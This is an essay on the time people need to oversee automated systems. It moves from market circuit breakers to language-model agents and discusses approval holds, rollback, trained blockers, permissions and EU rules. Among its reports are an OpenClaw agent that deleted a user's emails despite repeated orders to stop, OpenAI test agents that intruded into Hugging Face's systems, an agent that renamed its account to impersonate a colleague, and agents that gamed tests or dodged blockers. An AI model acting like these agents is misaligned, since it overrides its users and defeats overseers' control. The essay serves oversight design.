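China had a worse experience with automatic stops. From the beginning of 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 share index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016). CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016) reports that on January 4, the first day of trading, the 5% halt came at about 1:13 p.m. When trading resumed, prices plunged again and reached the 7% limit. On January 7, both halts came so early that the exchanges were open for less than 15 minutes in total, according to DW's *China shares trade suspended* (2016). The regulator suspended the system that evening.

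Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reported that a spokesman for the regulator said the circuit breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good. Analysts thought the limits were too low and too close together. After the first pause, a further fall of only two percentage points would stop trading until the next day. In the US, the first two limits are six percentage points apart, and reaching the second causes only another short pause.

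This gives traders a reason to hurry. Suppose that a trader expects to gain 0.5% by waiting for a better price, but would lose 3% if a halt trapped her overnight. If p is the chance of a halt before she sells, waiting pays only if

0.5 × (1 − p) > 3p

so she should sell at once when p exceeds one in seven. Her sale pushes the price closer to the limit, which raises p for everyone else. Economists call this pull towards the limit the magnet effect.

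*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with and without a circuit breaker. In the market with one, prices swung more violently and trading surged as prices neared the limit, which made a halt more likely. Data from real markets supported these predictions. In a 2017 draft, the researchers had already found that simply having a circuit breaker makes prices more likely to reach the level that triggers it.

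The magnet effect is hard to measure in real markets because a market close to its limit is already falling fast and might have kept falling without the limit. Studies of China disagree. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts increased volatility and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information, while other work found no magnet effect. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined the separate ceilings on how far individual shares could rise in a day. By one measure, the pull towards these ceilings was six times as strong when the market index came within 3% of the circuit breaker's limit, but this evidence came from only a small group of shares.

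China's failure is a good argument against setting two limits close together, but a weaker one against short pauses in general. The five-second pause in 2010 gave traders little reason to fear being trapped. E-mini traders also had little chance to rush to sell before a limit was reached, because the pause was meant to prevent a cascade of further falls and did not depend on a well-known daily percentage.

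### What makes a pause workable

A stock exchange can pause trading because every order for a share on that exchange passes through its computers. It doesn't need the programs that send the orders to cooperate, or to know how they work. When a share trades in several places, all of those places have to stop together, which is why other prices kept falling when one futures contract was paused in 2010. A language-model agent may work through an email service, a code store and a payment company, with no single operator able to halt all three.

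Orders are also easy to withdraw, because an order is only an offer until a buyer and a seller match. Exchanges can sometimes cancel even completed trades. An email has no such stage between being written and taking effect unless somebody builds in a delay before it is sent. People still own their shares while a market is closed, although they may urgently need to sell them. A car on a motorway, by contrast, has to do something safe during a pause, and just switching off its software could cause the crash that the pause was meant to prevent.

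Finally, traders and regulators can agree in advance that a 7% fall in an index is serious enough for a pause, even if many would have chosen another number. The index is public and a computer can check it continuously, though on August 24 it was partly out of date. For an agent that answers mail or edits files, a count of actions is just as easy to check but is a poor sign of whether they are harmful. An agent that pays invoices is closer to the market case because its bank handles every payment, can hold each one for a few minutes, and can stop payments when the hourly total passes a limit. A single wrong payment of an ordinary size would still go through.

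## Supervising AI agents that work on computers

A language-model agent uses a language model to choose its actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending email. If it goes wrong and no bank or exchange stops it, the person who gave it the task usually has to notice the problem, often by reading what the agent has written, and then stop or redirect it.

### How fast these agents work

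A single step of such an agent is slow compared with Mountain Car or the stock market. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source programmers used coding agents. The agents made an average of about nine tool calls per request, each a single operation such as reading a file or running a command. In Claude Code, the median turn, from the request until the agent stopped, lasted about 20 seconds. These figures suggest that a step usually takes a few seconds, longer than most reactions measured in the laboratory.

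The difficulty is that a person has to read before she can react. Suppose that she reads 240 words a minute, or 4 a second, and that the model writes 75 words a second. These are round figures for illustration, since reading speed varies with the text and writing speed with the model. The model is then faster by a factor of

75 / 4 ≈ 19

A supervisor who reads everything in order needs about 19 seconds to read what the model writes in one second. If the model makes a mistake 10 seconds into a 20-second turn, she reads about it more than three minutes after the turn began, long after it has ended. Models also pause while commands run, but even a model that writes only half the time produces text about 9 times as fast as she can read it.

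Running agents in parallel multiplies the output. Four agents writing at full speed produce text 75 times as fast as she can read it, and the time she needs to reorient herself further reduces the number she can supervise. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, the agent handed at least one task to a second agent.

Long turns add to the backlog. About one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. If the model wrote for half of a 55-minute turn, its output would take more than eight hours to read. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the length of these rare turns nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and then fell somewhat.

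Agents can produce a lot of text to answer even a simple question. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, published by the research institute Data & Society, describes five agents that worked together to find which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. A person would need half an hour to read that much text, and a model that writes 75 words a second could produce it in about a minute and a half.

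Few people try to read every word. They skim, look at which files changed, or run the program to see whether it works. Someone who reads one word in 19 can keep pace with the model, but she will catch a mistake only if it shows up in the part she reads.

### Corrections that arrive out of date

Someone who spots a mistake can type a correction while the agent works, but the agent may have moved on before she sends it. Suppose she sees a plan to change how a program stores dates and spends 20 seconds typing an objection. In that time, the agent tries the change, sees a test fail and goes back to the old format. If she writes only "use the other format", the agent may switch to the new format, which she wanted to avoid.

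The text a supervisor sees after correcting an agent can also be out of date. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang (2026) gives the example of a coding agent whose user tells it mid-task to leave a program's interface unchanged. The server may still hold text from the abandoned plan and has to keep it from reaching the user. If some got through, the user might think the correction had failed and send another, much as an operator who steers a robot using delayed images corrects the same error twice.

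A correction may also have to wait. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) distinguishes steering, in which the user's message is queued until the running tool calls finish, from interrupting, which discards the rest of the turn and may force the agent to repeat work. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes another assistant that handles steering similarly, adding the user's message before the model's next step without stopping the running command.

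The wait can be much longer than the average command suggests. Suppose that an agent runs nine commands of 2 seconds each and then a set of tests that takes 62 seconds. The average command takes 8 seconds, so one might expect a message to wait 4 seconds. But a message sent at a random moment is most likely to arrive during the tests. The average wait is

(9 × 2² + 62²) / (2 × 80) ≈ 24 seconds

where 80 seconds is the total running time. This does no harm if the long command is a set of tests. If the long command is the mistake, for instance because it is deleting a large folder, the correction arrives when the folder is gone.

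The software's rules for such cases can be hard to guess. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computer and control from a chat app. According to *Steering queue*, part of its manual, a waiting correction makes the agent finish its current command and skip the rest of the sequence. If the agent has launched several commands together, all of them run to the end. A special stop command aborts the run, but a request to stop in ordinary language may just join the queue. According to the manual, such a request doesn't confirm that the work has stopped, and a message marked as sent may still be unread. If the agent is waiting for a background command, interrupting the wait leaves that command running.

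Some of these delays are getting shorter. OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) announced in September that on some connections a correction no longer has to wait for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to finish its response.

An agent may also apply a late message to the wrong action. OpenClaw places waiting corrections after the results of the latest commands. Suppose someone types "undo that" about a change to an invoice template, but the agent renames a customer file before it reads the message. The message now follows the renaming, so the agent may undo the renaming instead. The same misattribution occurs in Mountain Car, but a person who writes a message, unlike one who presses a key, can name the action she means. In OpenClaw, she can also reply to a particular chat message, and the model receives the quoted text with her reply.

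### Experiments on redirecting agents

After reading a clear correction, an agent still has to change what it is doing. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested whether agents do this, using 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. They rewrote each request so that it left something out, contained an error or included a condition that the user would later drop. After the agent had carried out the faulty request, the researchers replayed its run to the 60% point, inserted a message with the correct information and let the agent continue.

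The results below show how often the agent completed the corrected task within 10 or 30 actions after a message that added a missing requirement.

| Model | Within 10 actions | Within 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 38% |

Three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, succeeded only 23% to 30% of the time within 30 actions. All six models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. Most successes came within the first ten actions. At a few seconds per action, ten actions would add perhaps half a minute before the task was done correctly. The agent may have changed course sooner, because the count includes the actions needed to finish the task.

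The messages rarely did harm. With Opus 4.5, 70 tasks succeeded only when the agent received the message, and one succeeded only when it didn't. But the agent never had the correct information in the comparison runs, so the experiment can't show how many of the remaining failures happened because the message came late and how many because the task was too hard. The simulated users also wrote clear messages about the task as a whole. None of them commented on an old screen or wrote "undo that", so real corrections may well go wrong more often.

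In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) recorded how a model reasoned about a mathematics or programming problem, cut the reasoning off at points from 10% to 90% of its length, and inserted a change to the problem, such as a new value for a variable. Performance fell by up to 60% when the change came late. When the interruption came 30% of the way through, roughly 80% of the errors after such changes came from what they call self-doubt, in which the model fails to check the new information and use it.

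Orders to hurry or stop caused other failures. When told to answer faster, some models stopped reasoning and answered immediately, which accounted for over 90% of the new errors. When forced to stop reasoning, some models continued reasoning in the answer, which could become ten times as long. Adding a short instruction about how to treat the new information eliminated the loss of accuracy on two easier sets of math problems and reduced it on harder ones.

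The models were open-weight and worked on single problems without tools, so the percentages may not apply to agents. Still, the results suggest that a correction works best before the model has reasoned for long from the old facts, and a supervisor who has to read through the output first will often step in too late.

### How people supervise in practice

Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user changes the settings. Anthropic found that newer users let it approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by their 750th session. One reason may be approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

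Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are monitoring actively, which may be right. But users who approve every action have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse an action before it happens. The higher rate may therefore show people replacing approval with interruption. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten.

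The number of times people interrupt an agent is a poor measure of how many mistakes it makes. In a sample of 500,000, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves in 14%. Claude sorted the reasons into these categories, so they are approximate.

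Programmers mostly wait for the agent to finish before they object. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns but objected after about 46%, for example by correcting the result or reporting that it didn't work. The median turn lasted 20 seconds, so waiting usually loses little time, and it lets the person judge finished work. In the rare turn that lasts an hour, waiting can lose much more time. The programmers had chosen to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical.

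When an agent stops to ask a question, nobody has to react quickly, but findings differ on how often this happens. Anthropic found that on complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted it. The users and counting methods differed, and either difference could explain the gap.

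Outside programming, many agents seem to work under less time pressure. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed the builders of 86 agents in regular or trial use and interviewed 20 teams. Most of the agents ran only a few steps before a human intervened. In 66% of cases, the builders said the agent could take minutes or longer to respond, and some of the interviewed teams ran requests in hourly or overnight batches. An agent with that much time can usually also wait for a person. However, these findings rely on what volunteers reported about their own agents in 2025, when long runs were less common.

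Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. The researchers there run a task and then go through the results and logs, rather than watching the agents work.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the agent's figures were close enough to the right answer to pass the test. The researchers discovered the error only when they looked at how the agent had got its figures.

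The lead researcher had a quicker check for another task, in which an agent had to tell when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. He glanced at a graph of the left and right front legs, which took far less time than reading the log would. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so if the two lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong. But the graph can miss some errors. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that mixes them up can shift every label by one video frame while the graph still looks right.

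### Two incidents in 2026

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete or archive, and told it to do nothing until she said so. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that this had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. Her real inbox was much larger and filled the model's limited memory for the conversation, so the software replaced earlier parts with a summary, a process called compaction. Her instruction to wait was lost during compaction, and the agent began deleting emails.

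Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post and describes her screenshot. At 6:00 p.m. she asked from her phone what was going on. At 6:01 she told the agent not to do that, at 6:02 to stop, and at 6:03 to stop again, in capitals. It kept running commands to clear out old email. She ran to the computer that hosted the agent and stopped it there.

The accounts all appear to be based on Yue's own posts, but they differ on the damage. Yue wrote of the agent deleting her inbox, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it attempted to delete emails. In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026), Yue calls the move from a small trial inbox to her real one a "rookie mistake".

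The agent probably handled her messages as ordinary conversation. A test version of OpenClaw numbered for February 24, the day after her post, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt a run (OpenClaw, 2026). Under those rules, her 6:01 message should have stopped the agent. The new version still required the phrase to stand alone, so a longer sentence with the same meaning might not have worked.

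AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded actions in the intrusion, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the main activity to July 8 to 13. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on July 20, a week after the main activity ended.

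### Whether faster reactions would have helped

Reaction time made up little of the delay in either incident. Yue told the agent to stop about a minute after she first asked what it was doing. At least another minute passed before her last message, and then she still had to reach the computer. The delay mattered because the agent kept deleting, but most of it came after she had responded. A working stop button on her phone would have saved far more time than quicker reflexes.

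Nobody at OpenAI recognised what was happening for days. The actions against Hugging Face averaged about two a minute, which one person could have followed with the right log open, although they probably came in bursts. Looking at the log might not have been enough. An internal team had noticed related behaviour in late May, but the people who led the response to an earlier security incident on July 5 did not grasp its significance. A second of reaction time makes no practical difference on the timescale OpenAI has since set for its response. CyberScoop reports that the company now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and to pause the work automatically if the problem remains unresolved.

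Errors in less dramatic failures also tend to go unnoticed for a long time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically came 18% of the way through, and the visible failure typically followed after another 67% of the run. In a run of 100 steps, someone who understood the error would have had dozens of steps to correct it. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. A language model did the analysis, and no human supervised the runs, so the results don't measure how many errors a person would have caught.

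In one of the paper's examples, an agent in a simulated software company needed information from a colleague. It renamed its own account to match the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else, and was still waiting for an answer when the run ended after 22 minutes. Anyone who checked while it waited could have seen that it was stuck, but would have had to go back through the log to find out why.

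In the fruit fly task, the result looked right, and only someone who knew the proper method and checked for it could have found the fault. Watching in real time would not have been enough. Coding agents may cause similar problems. Baumann and colleagues used a program to search the code that people had accepted for security flaws. It found 0.47 new flaws per thousand lines where an agent had written nearly all the code, and 0.12 where people had written all of it. Users pushed back about equally often in both kinds of session, so they were evidently paying some attention, but many may not have recognised insecure code. The projects may also have differed in ways that affect security, so the comparison is only suggestive.

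Reaction time decides the outcome only in a narrow range of cases. Suppose an agent shows a 20-word command before running it, and a person is already watching. She needs 5 seconds to read it and perhaps 1 second to decide and press "stop". She will be too late if the command runs after 3 seconds, even if she reacts instantly, and in time if it runs after a minute, even if she takes ten times as long to react. Her reaction time matters only when the command runs a little more than 5 seconds after it appears.

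Some agents leave a supervisor only seconds to step in. Five of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed needed their agents to respond in real time, and two of them had built agents that talk to people aloud. A supervisor who hears such an agent begin a false promise to a customer has a second or two to cut it off. Small failures like this rarely become public, so the known incidents probably understate how often seconds matter.

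People have time to repair the damage from most agent actions. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as those that sent an email to a customer. If such a call runs as soon as the agent chooses it, even someone watching closely can't read it in time to stop it.

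## Arrangements that give people time to decide

People can't react much faster than they do now, but an agent's actions don't all have to take effect immediately. A designer can make the agent wait, make its actions reversible, train a machine to intervene on a person's behalf, or restrict the agent before it starts. Each of these measures slows the agent, makes it less useful or adds labour, and none of them catches every mistake.

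### Holding an action for approval

An approval hold slows the agent down. Suppose that an agent's steps take 2 seconds each and that 5% of them wait 60 seconds for a person's approval. The average step then takes

2 + 0.05 × 60 = 5 seconds

so the agent works at 40% of its full speed. Slowing every step to 5 seconds would cost just as much, but it would give the overseer only 3 extra seconds per action, which is too little to read a 20-word command. A hold saves the lost time for the few actions that need it.

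The overseer's time also limits the arrangement. One step in 20 needs approval, so the agent runs for 40 seconds between requests. If she spends the full minute reviewing each one, the fan-out formula gives 40/60 + 1, or about 1.7 agents, so she can't keep even two fully busy.

The agent can save time by doing other work while it waits for approval. Twenty steps with one approval normally take 100 seconds, 40 for the work and 60 for the wait. If ten of the steps don't depend on the answer, the agent can do them during the wait, and the total falls to 80 seconds, or 4 seconds per step.

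Work that continues while a person decides can, however, make an approval out of date. Suppose a team may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. An agent asks a manager for permission to spend the last credit, and while she considers the request, a second agent spends it. If she then approves the request and the first agent goes ahead, the team will have spent 11 credits.

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) compared several ways of handling this. In one test, a transfer waited a second for a simulated approval while other transfers arrived. Sixteen were unrelated to it, and one competed with it for the same budget.

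| Arrangement | Unrelated transfers completed during the wait | Competing transfer | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop everything | 0 of 16 | Waits | Stays valid |
| Stop nothing, then check again | 16 of 16 | Goes through | No longer valid |
| Freeze only the affected budget | 16 of 16 | Waits, then fails | Stays valid |
| Reserve the requested amount | 16 of 16 | Fails at once | Stays valid |

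Reserving the amount looks best, but it would have greater drawbacks with a real person, who might take an hour to answer. Nobody else could use the money during that time, and if she then refused, the competing transfer would have failed unnecessarily. Reservations also suit only things that people can count, such as money, seats or stock.

A hold can also fail because the overseer never sees the harmful action or approves it by mistake. Suppose the rules send 90% of harmful actions to her and she wrongly approves 30% of those, the share of rare tools that people missed in the baggage-scan experiment. She would stop 63% of all harmful actions. A longer wait doesn't help with the actions that never reach her, and it may not help much with the others, since people who seldom find a problem tend to answer quickly.

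Fewer, larger decisions may hold an overseer's attention better. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests batch review, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together. This lets the overseer judge related actions in context. Batch review is safe only if the work stays in a draft until the overseer has seen it. A mistake early in the batch can also mean redoing everything after it.

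### Approvals that lapse

An approval depends on what the overseer knew when she gave it. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a test in which an agent read a protected file and asked for permission to change it. While the request waited, a second session got its own approval and saved a newer version. When the first approval came through, the software confirmed who was asking, which file the request concerned and whether the permission still existed. It didn't check whether the file had changed, so it overwrote the newer version. This was a single run, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how often it happens.

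*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes making each approval valid only in the situation it was given for, and only once. If a manager approves the payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval lapses and the agent can't pay. If the agent retries a payment after a network fault, the software finds that the approval has already been used and doesn't pay the invoice twice.

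The designer still has to decide which changes matter. Suppose that an approval takes 60 seconds and that the facts it depends on change at random, once every ten minutes on average. The chance that it is still valid when it arrives is

e^(−60/600) ≈ 90%

If the approval also lapsed whenever an unrelated record changed, and such changes happened once a minute on average, the chance of the approval surviving would fall to 33%. The overseer would have to consider the same action three times on average before an approval survived, and she would probably start to approve it without looking.

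In other cases the situation drifts gradually, so no single event shows that an approval is out of date. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, studied this in five simulated systems that adjust themselves to changing conditions, such as a sensor network that adapts its radio settings. They tested whether actions that were acceptable when approved were still acceptable eight simulator steps later. Depending on the system, between 3.4% and 24.7% were not.

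Their remedy gives each approval an estimated lifetime, up to a fixed maximum:

lifetime in steps = distance from the limit / typical recent change per step

In the sensor network, the limit was a loss of 10% of the data packets. If the network is losing 6%, and the figure has recently moved by about one percentage point per step, the approval lasts four steps. If the action would come later than that, the system uses a safe fallback. This reduced the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. In the sensor network, the system earned about the same reward as it did without the expiry rule, which suggests that it didn't achieve this by rejecting almost everything. If conditions change suddenly, the limit can still be crossed before the approval expires.

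The approver in these experiments was a program, but Shraga and colleagues argue that the problem affects any approver who answers late. In a system that acts every quarter of a second, eight steps last 2 seconds. A person who takes a minute to answer would be 240 steps late, and few approvals of single actions would still be valid by then. That person would do better to approve a rule, such as one that lets the network change its settings while it is losing less than 8% of its packets.

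### Undoing what the agent has done

An agent can also act first and reverse the action if it turns out badly. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) built a system that does this automatically. Developers write rules in ordinary language, and each rule names the tool that triggers it, the condition to look for and the repair. For example, when the agent runs code, one rule checks whether the code has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If it has, the agent must delete the copy and check that no other sensitive files are exposed. The system then ends the task and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

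Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three agents that used OpenAI's GPT-5 model. The table gives average times for tasks in which something went wrong.

| Agent | Agent's own work | Detecting the problem | Containing and repairing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 10.2 s | 6.9 s | 10.5 s |
| Simulated household robot | 20.8 s | 8.6 s | 22.2 s |
| Browser agent | 74.3 s | 11.7 s | 25.9 s |

Detection and repair together took 17 to 38 seconds. That is slower than a simple human reaction, but the agent takes no further steps while AIR checks the last one, so new actions can't add to the damage. With AIR, safe tasks took 40% to 44% longer for the robot and the browser agent.

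AIR detected more than 90% of the incidents for each agent and repaired more than 90% of those that could be repaired. It raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, though this is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%. The developers wrote the rules from the test's descriptions of what could go wrong, so the figures probably overstate how well AIR would handle incidents they had not anticipated.

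Xiao and colleagues marked 18 of the coding agent's 25 types of incident as irreversible, including posting sensitive files online and deleting them. Nearly four-fifths of the agent's 567 incidents belonged to these types. Some of the 18, such as writing biased code, look repairable, so the true share may be lower. The tasks were also chosen to be dangerous. In Anthropic's sample of ordinary tool calls, under 1% appeared irreversible.

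AIR can only prevent these incidents from happening again. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* likewise counts payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. A bank may recover a payment if the recipient cooperates, and a backup may restore a deleted file. But a company can't undo the leak of a password and can only change the password before someone uses it. *Regulating AI Agents* adds that a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to. At Knight Capital, the version the team restored contained the fault.

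A designer can sometimes add a delay during which an action can still be reversed. For example, an email program can keep each message in an outbox for a few minutes before sending it. If the overseer checks the outbox every 5 minutes and needs up to 1 minute to read and cancel a message, a delay of just over 6 minutes gives her time to stop any message she recognises as wrong. The agent can keep working during the delay, which it can't do under an approval hold. But if the overseer falls asleep, the outbox will still send a harmful message, while an approval hold would not.

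### Training a machine to intervene

Another approach is to collect a person's judgements slowly and let a machine apply them quickly. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (*Trial without Error*, 2017) tried this with agents learning to play Atari games. A person watched a slowed-down game and blocked any action about to cause what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe. The program replaced each blocked action with a safe one, penalized the agent and recorded the person's decision. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the blocker, trained on these records, took over from the person, and the game ran at full speed.

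In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, it was the agent shooting its own defensive barriers. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, while agents with a blocker caused none and still learned to play well. The Pong blocker also worked on other agents, including one that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden area.

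In Road Runner, the catastrophe was dying on the first level. This was harder to prevent because an agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of that level. An early blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent discovered that it could go to the top right corner of the screen and wait for its pursuer to kill it there. The blocker failed to detect the danger, probably because that position looked different from its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to what it was without oversight. A better blocker cut it to one-fiftieth of the rate without oversight.

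The time a person must spend on labelling is

time = seconds per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, that was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per example × 120 examples, or about 4.4 hours. The agent was a beginner and often tried to enter the forbidden area. Once it had learned to avoid the area, it made only about one attempt per 100,000 observations. With an agent like that from the start, the person would have needed 111 days to collect the same 120 examples, or 55 days if she had labelled twice as fast. Her speed matters much less than how rarely the agent makes mistakes.

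The blocker also has to stay in place. Pong agents that received penalties but were no longer blocked never quite stopped entering the forbidden area, because they gradually forgot what they had learned about it. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. If the cause of a disaster lies hundreds of frames earlier, a person who recognises only the final moment can't teach a blocker to prevent it.

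After the early Road Runner blocker failed, the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in its 20,000 training labels. The new blocker reduced deaths by a factor of 20. The researchers don't say what caused the mistakes, and reaction time may not have contributed, since the game was slowed down. But late labels would make a blocker worse in a predictable way.

Suppose a Pong paddle moves 4 pixels per step towards the forbidden area, and the overseer always blocks it three steps too late. A blocker trained on her decisions learns a boundary that is 12 pixels too low, so it responds within milliseconds but in the wrong place. Making it more cautious doesn't help, because all its training examples from the first three dangerous steps are labelled "safe". The designer has to shift the labels three steps earlier.

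Now suppose that her delay varies and is equally likely to be any whole number of steps from zero to six. She blocks one in seven actions at the first dangerous step. A blocked paddle goes no further, so at the second step she blocks one in six of the remaining actions, and the share reaches one-half only at the sixth. A blocker that intervenes when it estimates at least a 50% chance of a human block will therefore act five steps late, although the overseer was only three steps late on average. Lowering the threshold to 10% would make the blocker act at the first dangerous step, but it would also block more harmless actions. The model that replaced GUIDE's trainers could reproduce timing errors in their ratings in a similar way.

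A newer system avoids the problem by not using human interventions as training data. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, NightWatch, to monitor the screen while a larger model decides what to do on a computer. On one standard test, an agent acts an average of 6.5 seconds after it looks at the screen. If a dialog box covers a button in that time, the agent may click on the wrong thing. NightWatch can interrupt the larger model's reasoning or cancel the click. Its training labels came from a larger model and from recordings, which show exactly when the screen changed.

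On 49 tasks with changing web pages, NightWatch raised the success rate of the larger of two agents from 39.5% to 44.2%, a gain of about two tasks. On ordinary desktop tasks, the success rate stayed about the same, but the agent wasted half as much time. These gains are modest. The problem is also narrower than the one in the Atari experiments, since NightWatch detects whether a "delete" button has moved and does not judge whether the agent should press it.

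For judgements of that kind, Saunders and colleagues suggest having a blocker stop any action in an unfamiliar situation and send it to a person, who could judge it without hurry. This depends on the blocker detecting unfamiliar situations. The early Road Runner blocker had no such check, and one would need to catch cases like the agent's move to the corner.

### Permissions and limits set beforehand

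A restriction in place before the agent starts doesn't require anyone to react. If Summer Yue's agent had been allowed to read her email but not delete it, losing her instruction to wait would have done no damage. The restriction has to be outside the language model, in the email account or the software that runs the agent's commands, so that the model can't lose it.

A spending limit works together with the oversight delay. If nobody notices a fault until the next review, then

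greatest loss = limit per hour × longest delay in hours

A company that can bear a loss of $4,000 and reviews its agent's payments every eight hours should limit the agent to $500 an hour. If it reviewed the payments every two hours, it could allow $2,000 an hour. This assumes that the reviewer recognises a fault at the first review and stops the payments at once.

A limit on single payments is easier to enforce, but an agent can stay below it and still spend a lot through many small payments. A limit on the total prevents this if the software checks the total and records the payment in one protected operation. In one of Peng's tests, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. Software that checked the budget first and recorded the spending afterwards let through about 80. When Peng combined the two steps, exactly 50 went through.

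To set such a limit, a person has to know which quantity matters and how much of it is too much, but she doesn't have to foresee what might cause the excess. A spending limit works whether the agent misreads an invoice or a thief takes control of the agent. Market circuit breakers have the same advantage, because they trigger whatever the reason for a fall in prices.

Rules about behaviour require more foresight. Xiao and colleagues had GPT-5 write some of the rules for AIR. One rule warned against putting a metal fork in a microwave, which was too narrow to cover other dangerous objects. Another warned that a microwave may cause a fire, which was so broad that it could apply to heating a potato. Some of the proposed repairs, such as restoring a deleted file, were impossible. *Regulating AI Agents* describes the same weakness in emergency switches, since somebody has to specify in advance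 what will trigger them.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the ways an agent might fail, because developers build agents to work out for themselves how to do new tasks. This is a good argument against relying only on rules that prevent particular failures. It is a weaker argument against removing permissions, because an agent that can't send money can't send it even for an unforeseen reason. But that agent also can't pay a legitimate bill. Tight limits lead to requests for exceptions, which a person has to approve, and this brings back the delays and the tendency to approve out of habit.

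Limits are also useful only if people keep them up to date. Peng keeps the rules separate from the code that moves the money. Five changes to the rules, such as a longer budget period or a risk check, meant changing 18 lines of rules and 4 lines of payment code. When the rules were part of the payment code, the same changes took 22 lines, any of which could have broken the payments.

### What Article 14 requires

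Article 14 of the EU's AI Act governs human oversight of systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. These include safety components of certain regulated products and AI for listed purposes such as recruitment, education and the administration of justice. The article would cover an agent that screens job applicants, but usually not an ordinary coding agent.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for faults, interpret its output and remain aware that people tend to trust machines too much. They must also be able to reject or reverse its output and bring the system to a stop in a safe state.

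A stop button that works only after the harm is done arguably doesn't allow effective oversight, but the article gives no response time against which to test this. It also doesn't require anything like the demonstrations that the NRC expects of nuclear plant crews.

One clause does impose a delay when a system identifies people remotely, for instance from their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. Police, migration, border and asylum work is exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under the law.

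An online edition of *Article 14* gives December 2, 2027 as the starting date for the listed purposes and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. The EU postponed both dates in 2026.

*Regulating AI Agents* finds a gap between the Act's duties for those who make a system and its duties for those who use it. Providers must build in oversight measures or specify them for the organisation that uses the system. That organisation must follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers and suspend the system if it becomes dangerous, but the Act doesn't clearly oblige it to set up elaborate measures. The Act also assumes that people can understand what a system is doing as it happens, which is doubtful for an agent that writes 19 times as fast as they read.

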